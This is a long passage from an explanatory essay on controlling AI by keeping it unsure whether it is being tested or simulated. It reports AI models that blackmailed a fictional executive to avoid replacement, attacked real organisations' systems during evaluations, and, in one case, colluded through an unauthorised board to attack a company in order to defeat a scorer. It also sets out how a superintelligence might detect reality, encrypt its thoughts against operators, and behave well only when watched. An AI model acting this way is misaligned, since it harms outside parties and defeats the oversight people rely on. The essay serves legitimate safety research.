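The AI never gets out if x is 0, and if x is 1 it always gets out but then always does what it dislikes. Its best choice is between the two, at x = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). The table shows the results when R is 100.

| Number of tests | Chance of behaving each time | Chance of passing every test | Chance of passing and then misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 25% |
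| 10 | 90.0% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 0.002% | 0.00002% |

More tests make the AI more careful in each one, but they also give it more chances to misbehave, and the second effect is larger. Most of the protection comes from the AI revealing its misalignment before release, and much less from its restraint afterwards. This strict policy suits an operator for whom misbehaviour is at least R times as bad as good work is valuable, which seems right for a catastrophe. An operator with less to fear might do better to deploy even a misaligned AI and rely on its doubt about whether it is still being tested to keep it mostly well behaved, but only if she can commit in advance to a deployment rule.

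The AI's loss of memory matters. Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers every test but doesn't know how many there will be. If the operator can't commit to a plan, these tests become useless. The AI knows that after the largest possible number of tests, the next task must be real, so if it is misaligned it will misbehave then. An operator who foresees this learns nothing from its good behaviour up to that point. An AI that grows up through a series of nested worlds and remembers them is closer to this case than to the one in the table.

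With enough tests, the operator can catch almost every misaligned AI even if the AI sees clues about whether its task is real, provided each clue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The guarantee fails if some clue appears only in deployment.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

Chalmers proposed an earlier version of the plan that tried to remove all the clues. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of one of his talks, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills and no external input, and go slow. A red pill, a term from the film *The Matrix*, is anything an inhabitant could use to leave the simulation. The AI could act freely in its own world, and people could study it before deciding whether to give it access to theirs.

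In 2010, Chalmers concluded that a leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is of no use to people who can't observe it, and observing it lets information out. A far more intelligent AI that could talk to its observers would find something to say that made them release it. Even without a conversation, it could use texts people had written to model human psychology and act in ways that would persuade anyone watching. The builders would therefore have to keep information about themselves out of the simulation, but they can't remove all of it, because the design itself contains some. Chalmers imagines an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who look for flaws that reveal their creators' weaknesses.

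He still thought it safer to build early AIs in virtual worlds than to give them bodies in our world. If they turned out badly, people could leave them in isolation or slow their clock. He thought that switching the simulation off might be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious.

Designers could save computing power by simulating a simple physical world and running the AIs' minds separately. When these AIs examined their bodies, they would find no brains, and Chalmers expects they would come to believe in immaterial minds. A more suspicious AI might conclude that its mind was running on a computer somewhere else.

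*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* also relies on the hope that the AIs never suspect they are in a simulation. Human-level AIs would grow up in simulated societies, probably historical or fantasy worlds with little technology, where they might lack even the concept of a simulation. One would eventually gain decisive power and have to choose between saving its world and destroying it. The developers would keep the designs that chose well and train the final system outside the simulation. This tests how an AI behaves when it thinks the stakes are real, and it doesn't require the released AI to be unsure whether it is still being tested. The results would be worthless if an AI realised it was in a simulation and faked good behaviour. Teaching an AI to suspect tests everywhere makes this problem worse, because its good behaviour then reveals little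 about what it wants.

### Signs of reality

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that a superintelligent AI would know when it had left its test worlds. He asks readers how they would recognise the outside if slow, individually dumb aliens were running a copy of their mind through a series of nested simulations. He suggests several signs and warns that there will be others he hasn't thought of.

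Reality is the first world large enough to contain the origins of the AI and its operators. The computer game Minecraft may contain signs in English, but nothing in its history could have produced the language. To hide this, an operator who could alter the AI's beliefs would have to notice when it began to wonder about the signs and give it a false explanation that fitted everything else it knew. People can explain how their species and their computers arose within their universe, which is the kind of explanation the AI is looking for, even though they can't explain the origin of the universe itself.

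Reality also contains far more computing power than the AI uses. The AI could check this by experiment, for instance with fluids, whose motion takes a lot of computation to reproduce. In a small simulation, the operator could give the AI false memories of a successful experiment. A suspicious AI might then use the supposed computing power to find the prime factors of an enormous number, and make many of its later thoughts and actions depend on the answer. If the factors were false, errors would appear throughout its plans, and the operator would have to find and fix each one.

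The real world is hard to simulate convincingly because it responds to clever actions in ways that only a world full of minds could. In Soares's example, an AI makes superhumanly good trades on a stock market, and over the next day people make a billion trades in response. The operator of a simulation can easily generate a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that seem to come from intelligent humans. She might instead weaken the AI's ability to tell the difference, but that would probably make it worse at trading too. Or she could fill the simulation with intelligent minds, but then any harm the AI did during the test would be done to them, and running the test might itself be what Bostrom calls mind crime.

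Finally, reality has simple laws. A game is full of arbitrary details, so an AI living in one can infer that somebody built it, whereas a universe with physics like ours could plausibly exist on its own. Soares is less sure of this argument, which relies on the AI's judgment about which kind of world is more likely to exist without a builder, rather than on measurement like the others. To block that inference, the operator would have to change how the AI weighs hypotheses in general, which would affect everything else it believes.

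An AI that has known only simulations has less to compare them with than a person does. A person could recognize a game by holding two mirrors face to face, because games usually stop tracing light after a few reflections. An AI that grew up in the game would have no reason to expect more. But an AI could also use clues that don't involve physics. Developers train a general model on very varied data, while customers give it narrow jobs, with inputs that arrive in real time and delays that depend on the machine. To imitate all of this, a test would have to resemble each customer's actual use.

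One strong clue can be enough to convince an AI that it is probably not in a test. If an AI is 99% confident that it is in a test and then sees something 1,000 times as likely in the real world as in a test, its confidence should fall to about 9%.

### Fooling an AI that is trying not to be fooled

Once the AI reaches the real world, the operator can let it see signs that the world is real, as long as it believes that it could have seen the same signs in a test. Chen and colleagues place the same condition on clues. To create that belief, she would have to falsify the AI's checks in its early worlds and then let it find out. When a later check showed vast computing power, the AI would wonder whether she had falsified that one too.

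Soares points out that this gives the AI a reason to defend its mind against her. It might encrypt its thoughts so that it could keep thinking but she could no longer read them. Her task would also get harder as the AI learned, because any new way of combining what it knew might reveal the truth. He allows that she could succeed in principle, but he believes that anyone who understood a mind well enough to falsify all its checks, and to keep doing so as it grew more capable, could build an AI that they didn't need to fool. *The Reverse Basilisk* makes a similar point, that a creator intelligent enough to keep a superintelligence guessing would have better ways to ensure its alignment.

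This is plausible, though Soares offers it as an opinion without proof. An operator might be able to hide a fact from an AI without knowing which goals to give it. But she would have to keep hiding the fact from an AI that was working against her, while an AI with good goals would have no reason to resist.

The argument is strongest for superintelligent AI. A less capable system may miss most of the signs, and tests could then screen it before release. Soares expects people to need superhuman AI to remove the danger from other AIs, so he sees little use in a method that works only on weaker systems. His conclusion depends on his view of the wider danger, and a developer who only wants to know whether this year's model is safe to release may disagree.

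In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the proposal in *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they have heard the proposal from uncomfortably senior people at AI companies. They repeat the same signs, counting computing power as part of the size of reality, and conclude that an AI could recognise the real world with great confidence. They also note that existing models can often tell when they are in a test. They do not discuss an operator who edits the AI's memories, so the plan looks easier to defeat here than in Soares's earlier argument. Their argument is still a fair answer to the simple version, in which the builders change only the worlds.

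### Simulators beyond physics

None of these signs could rule out that our whole universe is a simulation. Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that people cannot rule this out, and an AI in our world could not either. Even if it discovered that its human operators were no longer testing it, it might still wonder whether somebody was simulating the operators.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* answers that this doubt has little to do with the nested worlds, since the AI could have it without ever having been in them. More importantly, the doubt gives the AI no particular reason to be kind to people. The AI knows human testers' motives and can be sure they would object to being killed, but it knows nothing about what simulators outside the universe would object to.

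Suppose the AI has credence s that such simulators exist. Let a be the chance that they would punish it for harming people, and b the chance that they would punish it for sparing them, with the same penalty L in both cases. The expected penalty that it avoids by sparing people is

s × (a − b) × L

If a and b are equal, this is zero, even if the AI is certain that it is simulated. If s is 50%, a is 2% and b is 1%, it is 0.5% of L, which the AI has to weigh against the resources people are using. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it about as likely that some distant being would be upset if the AI did not kill humans. They also expect superintelligences elsewhere in the universe to deal with one another for verifiable benefit, and not to care how an AI had treated people on Earth.

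Making a larger than b requires some idea of why anyone would run the simulation. In a reply to Chalmers, Prinz argues that if a superintelligence is inevitable, we are probably simulated already. People who follow Chalmers's plan would make simulated worlds on the way to building a superintelligence, which might then simulate many worlds to choose its best action, as a chess player thinks through possible games. Builders testing AIs would probably want to know how an AI in our world treats people. A superintelligence comparing possible futures might only want an accurate prediction, and would then have no reason to reward or punish anything. Simulations run by a later humanity would give the AI a clearer reason for mercy, if it had grounds to expect them.

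### Simulation Theology

Another approach is to tell the AI what the simulators want. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AIs a worldview he calls Simulation Theology. He begins with people with psychopathic traits, who often behave well only while someone is watching. He cites research in which those who believed they couldn't escape God's monitoring and punishment behaved much less antisocially than those who didn't. He wants to give AIs a belief that works the same way but is expressed in computing terms. The findings about humans may not carry over to AIs, and as he reports it, the research doesn't establish that the belief caused the better behaviour.

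The doctrine is that our universe is a simulation run by a "Higher-Level Optimizer" to train human minds for work in base reality, much as engineers train robots in simulation before giving them bodies. Each human life supplies data that improve a shared model of humanity. The AI is a by-product and cannot leave. If the AI kills people, the simulation loses its purpose, and the Optimizer is likely to shut the simulation down, which would end the AI too. The AI can't hide anything, because the Optimizer sees every computation.

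Habdank lists ten such beliefs and argues that leaving any of them out would give the AI a loophole. For example, the Optimizer needs people to live free and varied lives, so the AI can't satisfy it by enslaving them or putting them in identical virtual worlds. Only humans can pass into base reality, so the AI gains nothing by taking their place. The AI doesn't know the Optimizer's exact goal, which should discourage it from trying to game the system. The Optimizer can also steer chance events or override physics, so it might punish the AI without shutting it down.

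This doctrine supplies the missing reason to treat people well, but only by asserting it. Habdank suggests that an AI might find evidence for the doctrine in humanity's survival of existential dangers. But if there are many civilisations, some will survive by luck, and only the survivors will build AIs. An AI would then find narrow escapes in its makers' past even if nobody had arranged them, and it would also find wars and plagues that nobody stopped.

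The doctrine could also lead an AI that sincerely believes it to do harm. Habdank says that the Optimizer wants people to develop resilience under adversity, so the AI might decide that curing diseases would interfere with that. He lists such mistaken inferences about the Optimizer's goals as a limitation, along with the possibility that an AI will pretend to believe the doctrine, reject it in favour of something simpler, or find loopholes. The doctrine works only on an AI that wants to keep existing, and many safety researchers would prefer to weaken that motive.

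He proposes to test the idea in four phases:

1. Fine-tune existing models on scenarios in which the doctrine counts against deceiving people, then measure their honesty and look for mentions of the Optimizer in their reasoning.
2. Examine the models' internal workings for the doctrine's concepts, and check whether they remain stable under hostile prompts.
3. Write the doctrine into the principles that developers train a model to follow, and compare the result with standard methods.
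4. Include it in a model's original training.

He reports no results from any of the phases. The first would need few resources, and a fall in deception would be worth knowing about. Mentions of the Optimizer would show less, because a model trained on text about the Optimizer will probably mention it whether or not the model believes the text. None of the phases can easily show whether the belief would survive in an AI that was much more capable than its makers and had much to gain by giving it up.

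### Safety that depends on a mistake

These plans differ in how much they deceive the AI. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the operator hides which occasion is real but tells the AI exactly how the tests work, so an AI that gives some credence to being in a test is making no mistake. In the nested worlds, the operator lets the AI believe in a series of false realities and may falsify its memories. Under Simulation Theology, developers would teach the AI as fact something they have no good reason to believe. Habdank answers that what matters is whether the belief reduces deception, which does not depend on whether it is true.

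If the belief is false, it has to survive everything the AI ever learns, because seeing through it once would remove the AI's reason to behave. The AI would also know that its makers had lied about something basic, so they would find it hard to make promises it believed, such as good treatment if it admitted that its goals differed from theirs. An honest policy of random testing avoids this problem, but it gives up the hope of controlling a superintelligence permanently.

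Doubt about whether it is still in a test could also make a well-meaning AI more dangerous. If it suspects that the people around it are only part of a test, it may take less care not to hurt them. Chalmers holds that life in a perfect simulation can be roughly as good as life outside, which would give the AI a reason to be just as careful with simulated people. That reason does not extend to a simpler test world in which the people have no minds, and an AI that mistook our world for one of those could do real harm while believing that it was hurting no one.

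## What language models do when they think a situation is not real

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already face a small version of this uncertainty. Developers test them in invented situations, and people use them for real work. The model has to judge from the text it receives which kind of situation it is in. Researchers call the ability or tendency to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". An early sign came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted part of the text as a joke or to check its attention.

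Dr. Evil, Dave and the AI in the nested worlds are hypothetical, but researchers can put a real language model through the same staged situation hundreds of times, change what it has reason to believe, and count how often it takes each action.

### A billion conversations and a million tests

Suppose people hold a billion ordinary conversations with a model while its developers run a million tests on it (both figures are invented), and the model remembers nothing between them. Before it reads any input, all these occasions look the same to it, so Elga's indifference principle applies. Its credence that it is in a test should be 1 million out of 1,001 million, or about 0.1%. SSA and SIA agree here because the number of occasions of each kind is known.

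Testers stage temptations to see what a model will do. For example, a model sorting a company's email may find a secret that it could use to stop the company from replacing it. Suppose there are one million tests and one billion ordinary conversations, and that such temptations appear in half of the tests and in one in ten million of the conversations. That makes 500,000 staged temptations and 100 real ones, so a model that meets one should be 99.98% confident that it is in a test.

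| How often ordinary conversations contain the temptation | Real temptations | Credence in a test on meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | 0.5% |

A temptation is a strong clue that the model is being tested only because real temptations are so rare. The clue will weaken as companies give models access to more of their email, passwords and money. Developers could also weaken it by staging fewer temptations. With 100 staged and 100 real, the model's credence that it is being tested would be 50%. But if the model gives in to one temptation in a thousand, a hundred tests will probably not catch it doing so.

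A test can still work when the model is almost sure it is being tested. If the 100 real temptations look exactly like the staged ones, the model should be equally confident in every case that it is being tested, and should misbehave equally often in both groups. A misaligned model would then have reason to behave unless it stood to gain more than 5,000 times what it could lose. The test can fail if small details distinguish the groups, because the model can then behave well in the staged cases and badly in the real ones. A well-meaning model may also do harm in the 100 real cases if it decides that nothing in a test matters.

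### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor.

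Li and colleagues ran a similar study on newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model several questions, such as whether a user would receive the output or an evaluator would score it, and averaged the answers. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model scored highest within each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

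The newer study also found a bias in how researchers make these measurements. Models rated real transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, whichever model was judging. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when in a fair comparison it should explain none. Models that appear to recognise tests may therefore be partly reacting to writing style. The wording of the question also affects the results. GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts from two sets of work-like tests as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but did so about nine times in ten when asked about their origin.

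A model that scores 0.89 may still be wrong most of the time when it suspects a test. More than half the transcripts in this study came from tests, compared with about one occasion in a thousand in the invented example. If a model in that example flagged 80% of the tests and 20% of the ordinary conversations, it would flag 800,000 tests and 200 million conversations, and only 0.4% of its suspicions would be correct. When tests are rare, a general sense that a situation is artificial is weak evidence of a test, but a staged temptation is much stronger evidence because it hardly ever appears outside tests.

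Asking a model whether a transcript is a test also suggests that it might be one, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well a model would recognize tests unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

Developers who try to make their tests more realistic have to keep doing so. In December 2026, OpenAI reported that each generation of its models recognises tests more easily than the last. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company warned that models can recognise even a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

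### Blackmail in a company that does not exist

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it expects that nobody will get hurt.

The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), which put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learns that an executive named Kyle plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmailing him seemed to be the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it faced only the threat of replacement.

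The researchers then added a notice telling the model to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time, and it gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being evaluated.

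This fits the idea that models behave better when they think they are being tested, and Anthropic infers that its tests may underestimate how badly models would behave in a realistic setting. But the model's own verdict determined which group each run fell into. Every run began with the same text, so a consistent reasoner would have judged the situation equally likely to be real each time. Random variation early in the model's reasoning could have led to both its verdict and its choice about blackmail, so the verdict may not have caused the choice.

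The notice itself may have made Claude Opus 4 less likely to blackmail Kyle. Even in the runs that the model called real, it blackmailed him much less often than it did without the notice. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a situation is real without considering the question. If so, raising the possibility of a test may have restrained the model even when it went on to reject that possibility. Any instruction to stop and deliberate might have had the same effect.

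The scenario is also very contrived, as almost any scenario must be if it rules out every decent option. By the reasoning in the invented example, a model in it should be nearly certain that it is being tested. The 21.4% of runs in which Claude Opus 4 decided that the scenario was real may therefore reflect lapses in its judgement more than what it would do with good evidence that the company and Kyle were real.

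### Telling a model that it is being tested

A cleaner method is to control what the model is told. In a small experiment described in the post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Some runs began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

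| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model barely reacted, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour in obvious traps did not extend to every test. The added line also tells the model both that it is being tested and that the test is about behaviour, which comes close to asking it to behave well.

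A study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, suggests that this second piece of information can matter more than the first. Infobae reports that they compared how often six models followed warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar real work, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six followed the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases.

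The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this result, since a model that mistakes a warning for a malicious instruction planted in the material it is reading has a reason to ignore it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting planted instructions.

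Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Their result still rules out marking down models' scores on the assumption that awareness always makes them look safer. That correction would have moved these six scores in the wrong direction.

A model can be watched without being tested, since a developer can also monitor real work. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports that Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. They told the models either that someone might monitor the answers or that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, the rate at which a model followed the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the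 model. Models with large differences often mentioned possible retraining when they thought someone might be watching. A model can react this way without doubting that the situation is real, so a change in its behaviour during a test may come from thinking it is watched rather than from thinking the situation is unreal.

### Training that changes the test as well as the model

Developers usually use more tests to check whether training has improved a model's behaviour, so a model that has become better at recognising tests can look as if its character has improved. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, reported on training meant to reduce covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Two models, o3 and o4-mini, learned to read and reason about a set of rules against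 scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' greater awareness of their situation might have confounded these results.

Suppose o3 originally took every test for a real situation, and the training only taught it to recognise tests and behave perfectly in those it recognised. It would have to recognise roughly 97% of the tests for covert actions to fall from 13% to 0.4%. That seems a lot, so the training probably changed how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. But nobody can say by how much without knowing how often it recognised a test and didn't mention it.

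Awareness of being tested can also grow without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the share of tests where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as it used reinforcement learning to make them more capable. It calls such reasoning "metagaming", whether it occurs in training, testing or real use. This is unsurprising, since a model rewarded for high scores can benefit from working out who awards them and how. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) add in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

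Later models seem to have continued the trend. In November 2026, Anthropic published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model. An investigator used tools to read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far that activity showed the model treating an audit as a test and letting this affect a real choice. The figures below are the shares of audit transcripts that reached Anthropic's threshold, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

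| Model | Share of audits in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair. If awareness made the model behave better in that 43% of audits, the audits overstate its safety, and if it behaved worse, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, they understate it.

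### What a model says and what moves it

Most of these experiments rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may not reflect what actually produces the action. For this reason, Anthropic says it can't be sure of its conclusions about the blackmail runs. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but didn't obviously act as though they were unaware of them. For case studies in a 2026 report, Anthropic picked runs in which the model had not said it was in a test, but added that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

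Researchers therefore also look inside the models. A linear probe is a simple formula used to predict something about a text from the numbers a model computes while reading it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six models and found that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but they may not use it, and a probe may pick up a difference in vocabulary that has little to do with any belief about being tested.

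Steering experiments give stronger evidence of cause than remarks in a model's written reasoning, because the researchers make the change themselves. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that correlates with awareness of being tested, then strengthen or remove it while the model runs. Li and colleagues cite several teams who found that this changed behaviour relevant to safety. The direction may also represent more than the belief that the model is being tested, such as a general sense that a text is artificial.

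*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. It finds that how well a model detects tests, how much its behaviour changes when it detects one, and how easily researchers can control that change can diverge substantially. So a high score on a detection benchmark doesn't establish that a model behaves differently in real use.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

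### When real organisations look like part of the exercise

A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. Hsu and Arnesen examined real Codex work and found that the models mentioned being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. A false suspicion may do no harm if it makes a model more careful, but it is dangerous if the model concludes that the people and computers it is dealing with are not real.

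Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six evaluation runs that year in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The evaluations ask a model to break into mock computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company. Anthropic reports that the models at first treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They responded differently as signs appeared that the systems were real.

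- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company's systems. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four on the grounds that the target was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that what it was about to do would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation, and the harmful software it released ran on 15 real systems.
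- An internal research model attacked one company's system, later concluded from what it found there that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 had some good evidence that it had reached the real world, but it interpreted this as evidence of the opposite, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. A model whose training data ends before the present may easily find the real date suspicious. When automated systems elsewhere on the internet began to run its software, it took them for scripted actors. Soares expects a superintelligent AI to recognise reality from the way the world responds to it. Mythos 5 is not superintelligent, so this case doesn't refute him, but it shows how a capable model that starts from a false assurance can interpret each new clue to fit that assurance.

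The models had good reason to trust their instructions at first. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them, about one in 23,500, involved these intrusions. A model that knew this figure would have been right to start out almost certain that its targets were fictional.

It did not need to become certain of the opposite before stopping. Let p be its credence that the target is fictional, B the value of finishing the exercise, and H the harm of attacking a real organisation. It should stop when

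(1 − p) × H > p × B

If the harm is a thousand times the value of the exercise, the model should stop once it assigns more than about a 0.1% probability to the target being real. Starting from one in 23,500, it would reach that point after evidence about 24 times as likely with a real target as with a fictional one. Realistic scenery would not be enough, because builders of these exercises often include it. Signs as strong as those mentioned in the models' outputs probably would be enough. Mythos 5 compared how likely it was to be in a simulation or on the real internet, when it should have considered the consequences of being wrong.

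Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following their instructions under a false belief about their surroundings. That describes the research model well but Opus 4.7 less well, since four of the six runs continued after the model had recognised a real company. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. Only the newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents that involved different tasks.

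The other major incident that summer had a different explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help their group find ways to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

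These agents were right that someone was evaluating them but wrong about how. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In this case, expecting to be graded led the agents to try to defeat the scorer rather than restrain themselves, and they were prepared to harm an outside company in the process.

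Clearer instructions about which systems were real might have prevented the incidents at Anthropic. They would have done much less at OpenAI, where the agents already understood that they were going beyond their task. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave as though the consequences may be real, which would help in both cases. A model that always did so would act the same however likely it thought a test was, and its developers would not have to worry about how realistic their tests were. The drop from 34% to 7% in peralice's experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 was not yet such a model. A developer who tried to make an AI suspect tests everywhere would be relying on the AI to act differently when it suspects a test, which these principles are meant to prevent.

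### Suspecting a test and doubting the universe

A model can think it is in a test without thinking that the universe is a simulation. Testers invent the model's surroundings, which are often little more than a few pages of text. Kyle is a name in some emails, so nobody has to simulate his brain. The model has to judge whether its words and actions reach anyone real.

Evidence that a model is being tested is seldom evidence that the universe is simulated. For example, an implausible email suggests that somebody wrote it for a test, but it is not evidence about who or what might be simulating the world that person lives in.

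Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would know what human testers want but not what simulators outside the universe want. Current models find it hard to tell even what human testers want. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study often misjudged the purpose of one short test, and performed much worse when they did.

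## Rewarding merciful AIs in simulations run by a later humanity

An AI that had taken over the world would have no human testers left to please, but it might still wonder whether somebody was simulating it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would give it no reason to be kind, because it couldn't tell what the simulators wanted. Others have tried to give it a reason. They suggest that if humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares human goals, people should later simulate the unaligned AIs they might have built instead and reward the ones that spare humans. An unaligned AI that took over base reality would then have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations.

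### From Nelson's promise to anthropic capture

Rolf Nelson made the first known proposal of this kind in 2007, on a mailing list about AI. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) quotes its main parts. Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI first, he would test a copy of the rogue AI they might have built instead in a simulation, and turn it off if it destroyed the simulated humanity. A real rogue AI that had heard of the promise could not be sure it wasn't the copy.

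Nelson did not know which promise would work best, so he also promised to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise in 2007 would have been most likely to win over a rogue AI in 2040, and then to act as if he had made it. Turchin points out that the rogue AI may not believe that anyone will ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to it, or that it could model a rogue AI accurately.

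A blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), compares the proposal to the story of Dr. Evil and suggests that Elga would not really let such a threat deter him. The rogue AI has more reason to ignore the threat than Dr. Evil does, because he knows that his duplicate exists, while the AI knows only that someone promised to create one in a future that may never arrive. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists several reasons the promise might not be kept. People might not bother to run the simulations even if they took few resources. The simulations might also take too many resources, break the later civilisation's ethical rules, or let the simulated AI escape.

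In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named the general idea "anthropic capture", in which an AI behaves as possible simulators would wish because it thinks it may be simulated. He also described a "Hail Mary" approach for builders who could not specify good goals for their AI. They would give it the goal of following the wishes of other superintelligent AIs that might exist elsewhere, hoping that some of those AIs had values like ours. This requires enough control over the AI to give it that goal, while Nelson's promise is addressed to a rogue AI, whatever it wants.

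Turchin wrote his paper as a message for such an AI to read early in its development, while it was still unsure of itself. He asks it to spend a millionth of its resources on people. If the AI controlled a galaxy, he estimates, that share would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. He also estimates that publishing the message raises humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point, though he gives little basis for the number.

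### Ten planets for one

In 2024, David Matolcsi published a much more detailed scheme, which replaces Nelson's threat with a reward. It has four steps.

1. Humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. If computer simulations turn out not to be convincing enough, it can let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky.
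3. An unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, and the simulators watch what it does.
4. If it behaves as they wish, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in base reality, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

To earn the planets, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it and its successors will never harm people. People must be able to live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out.

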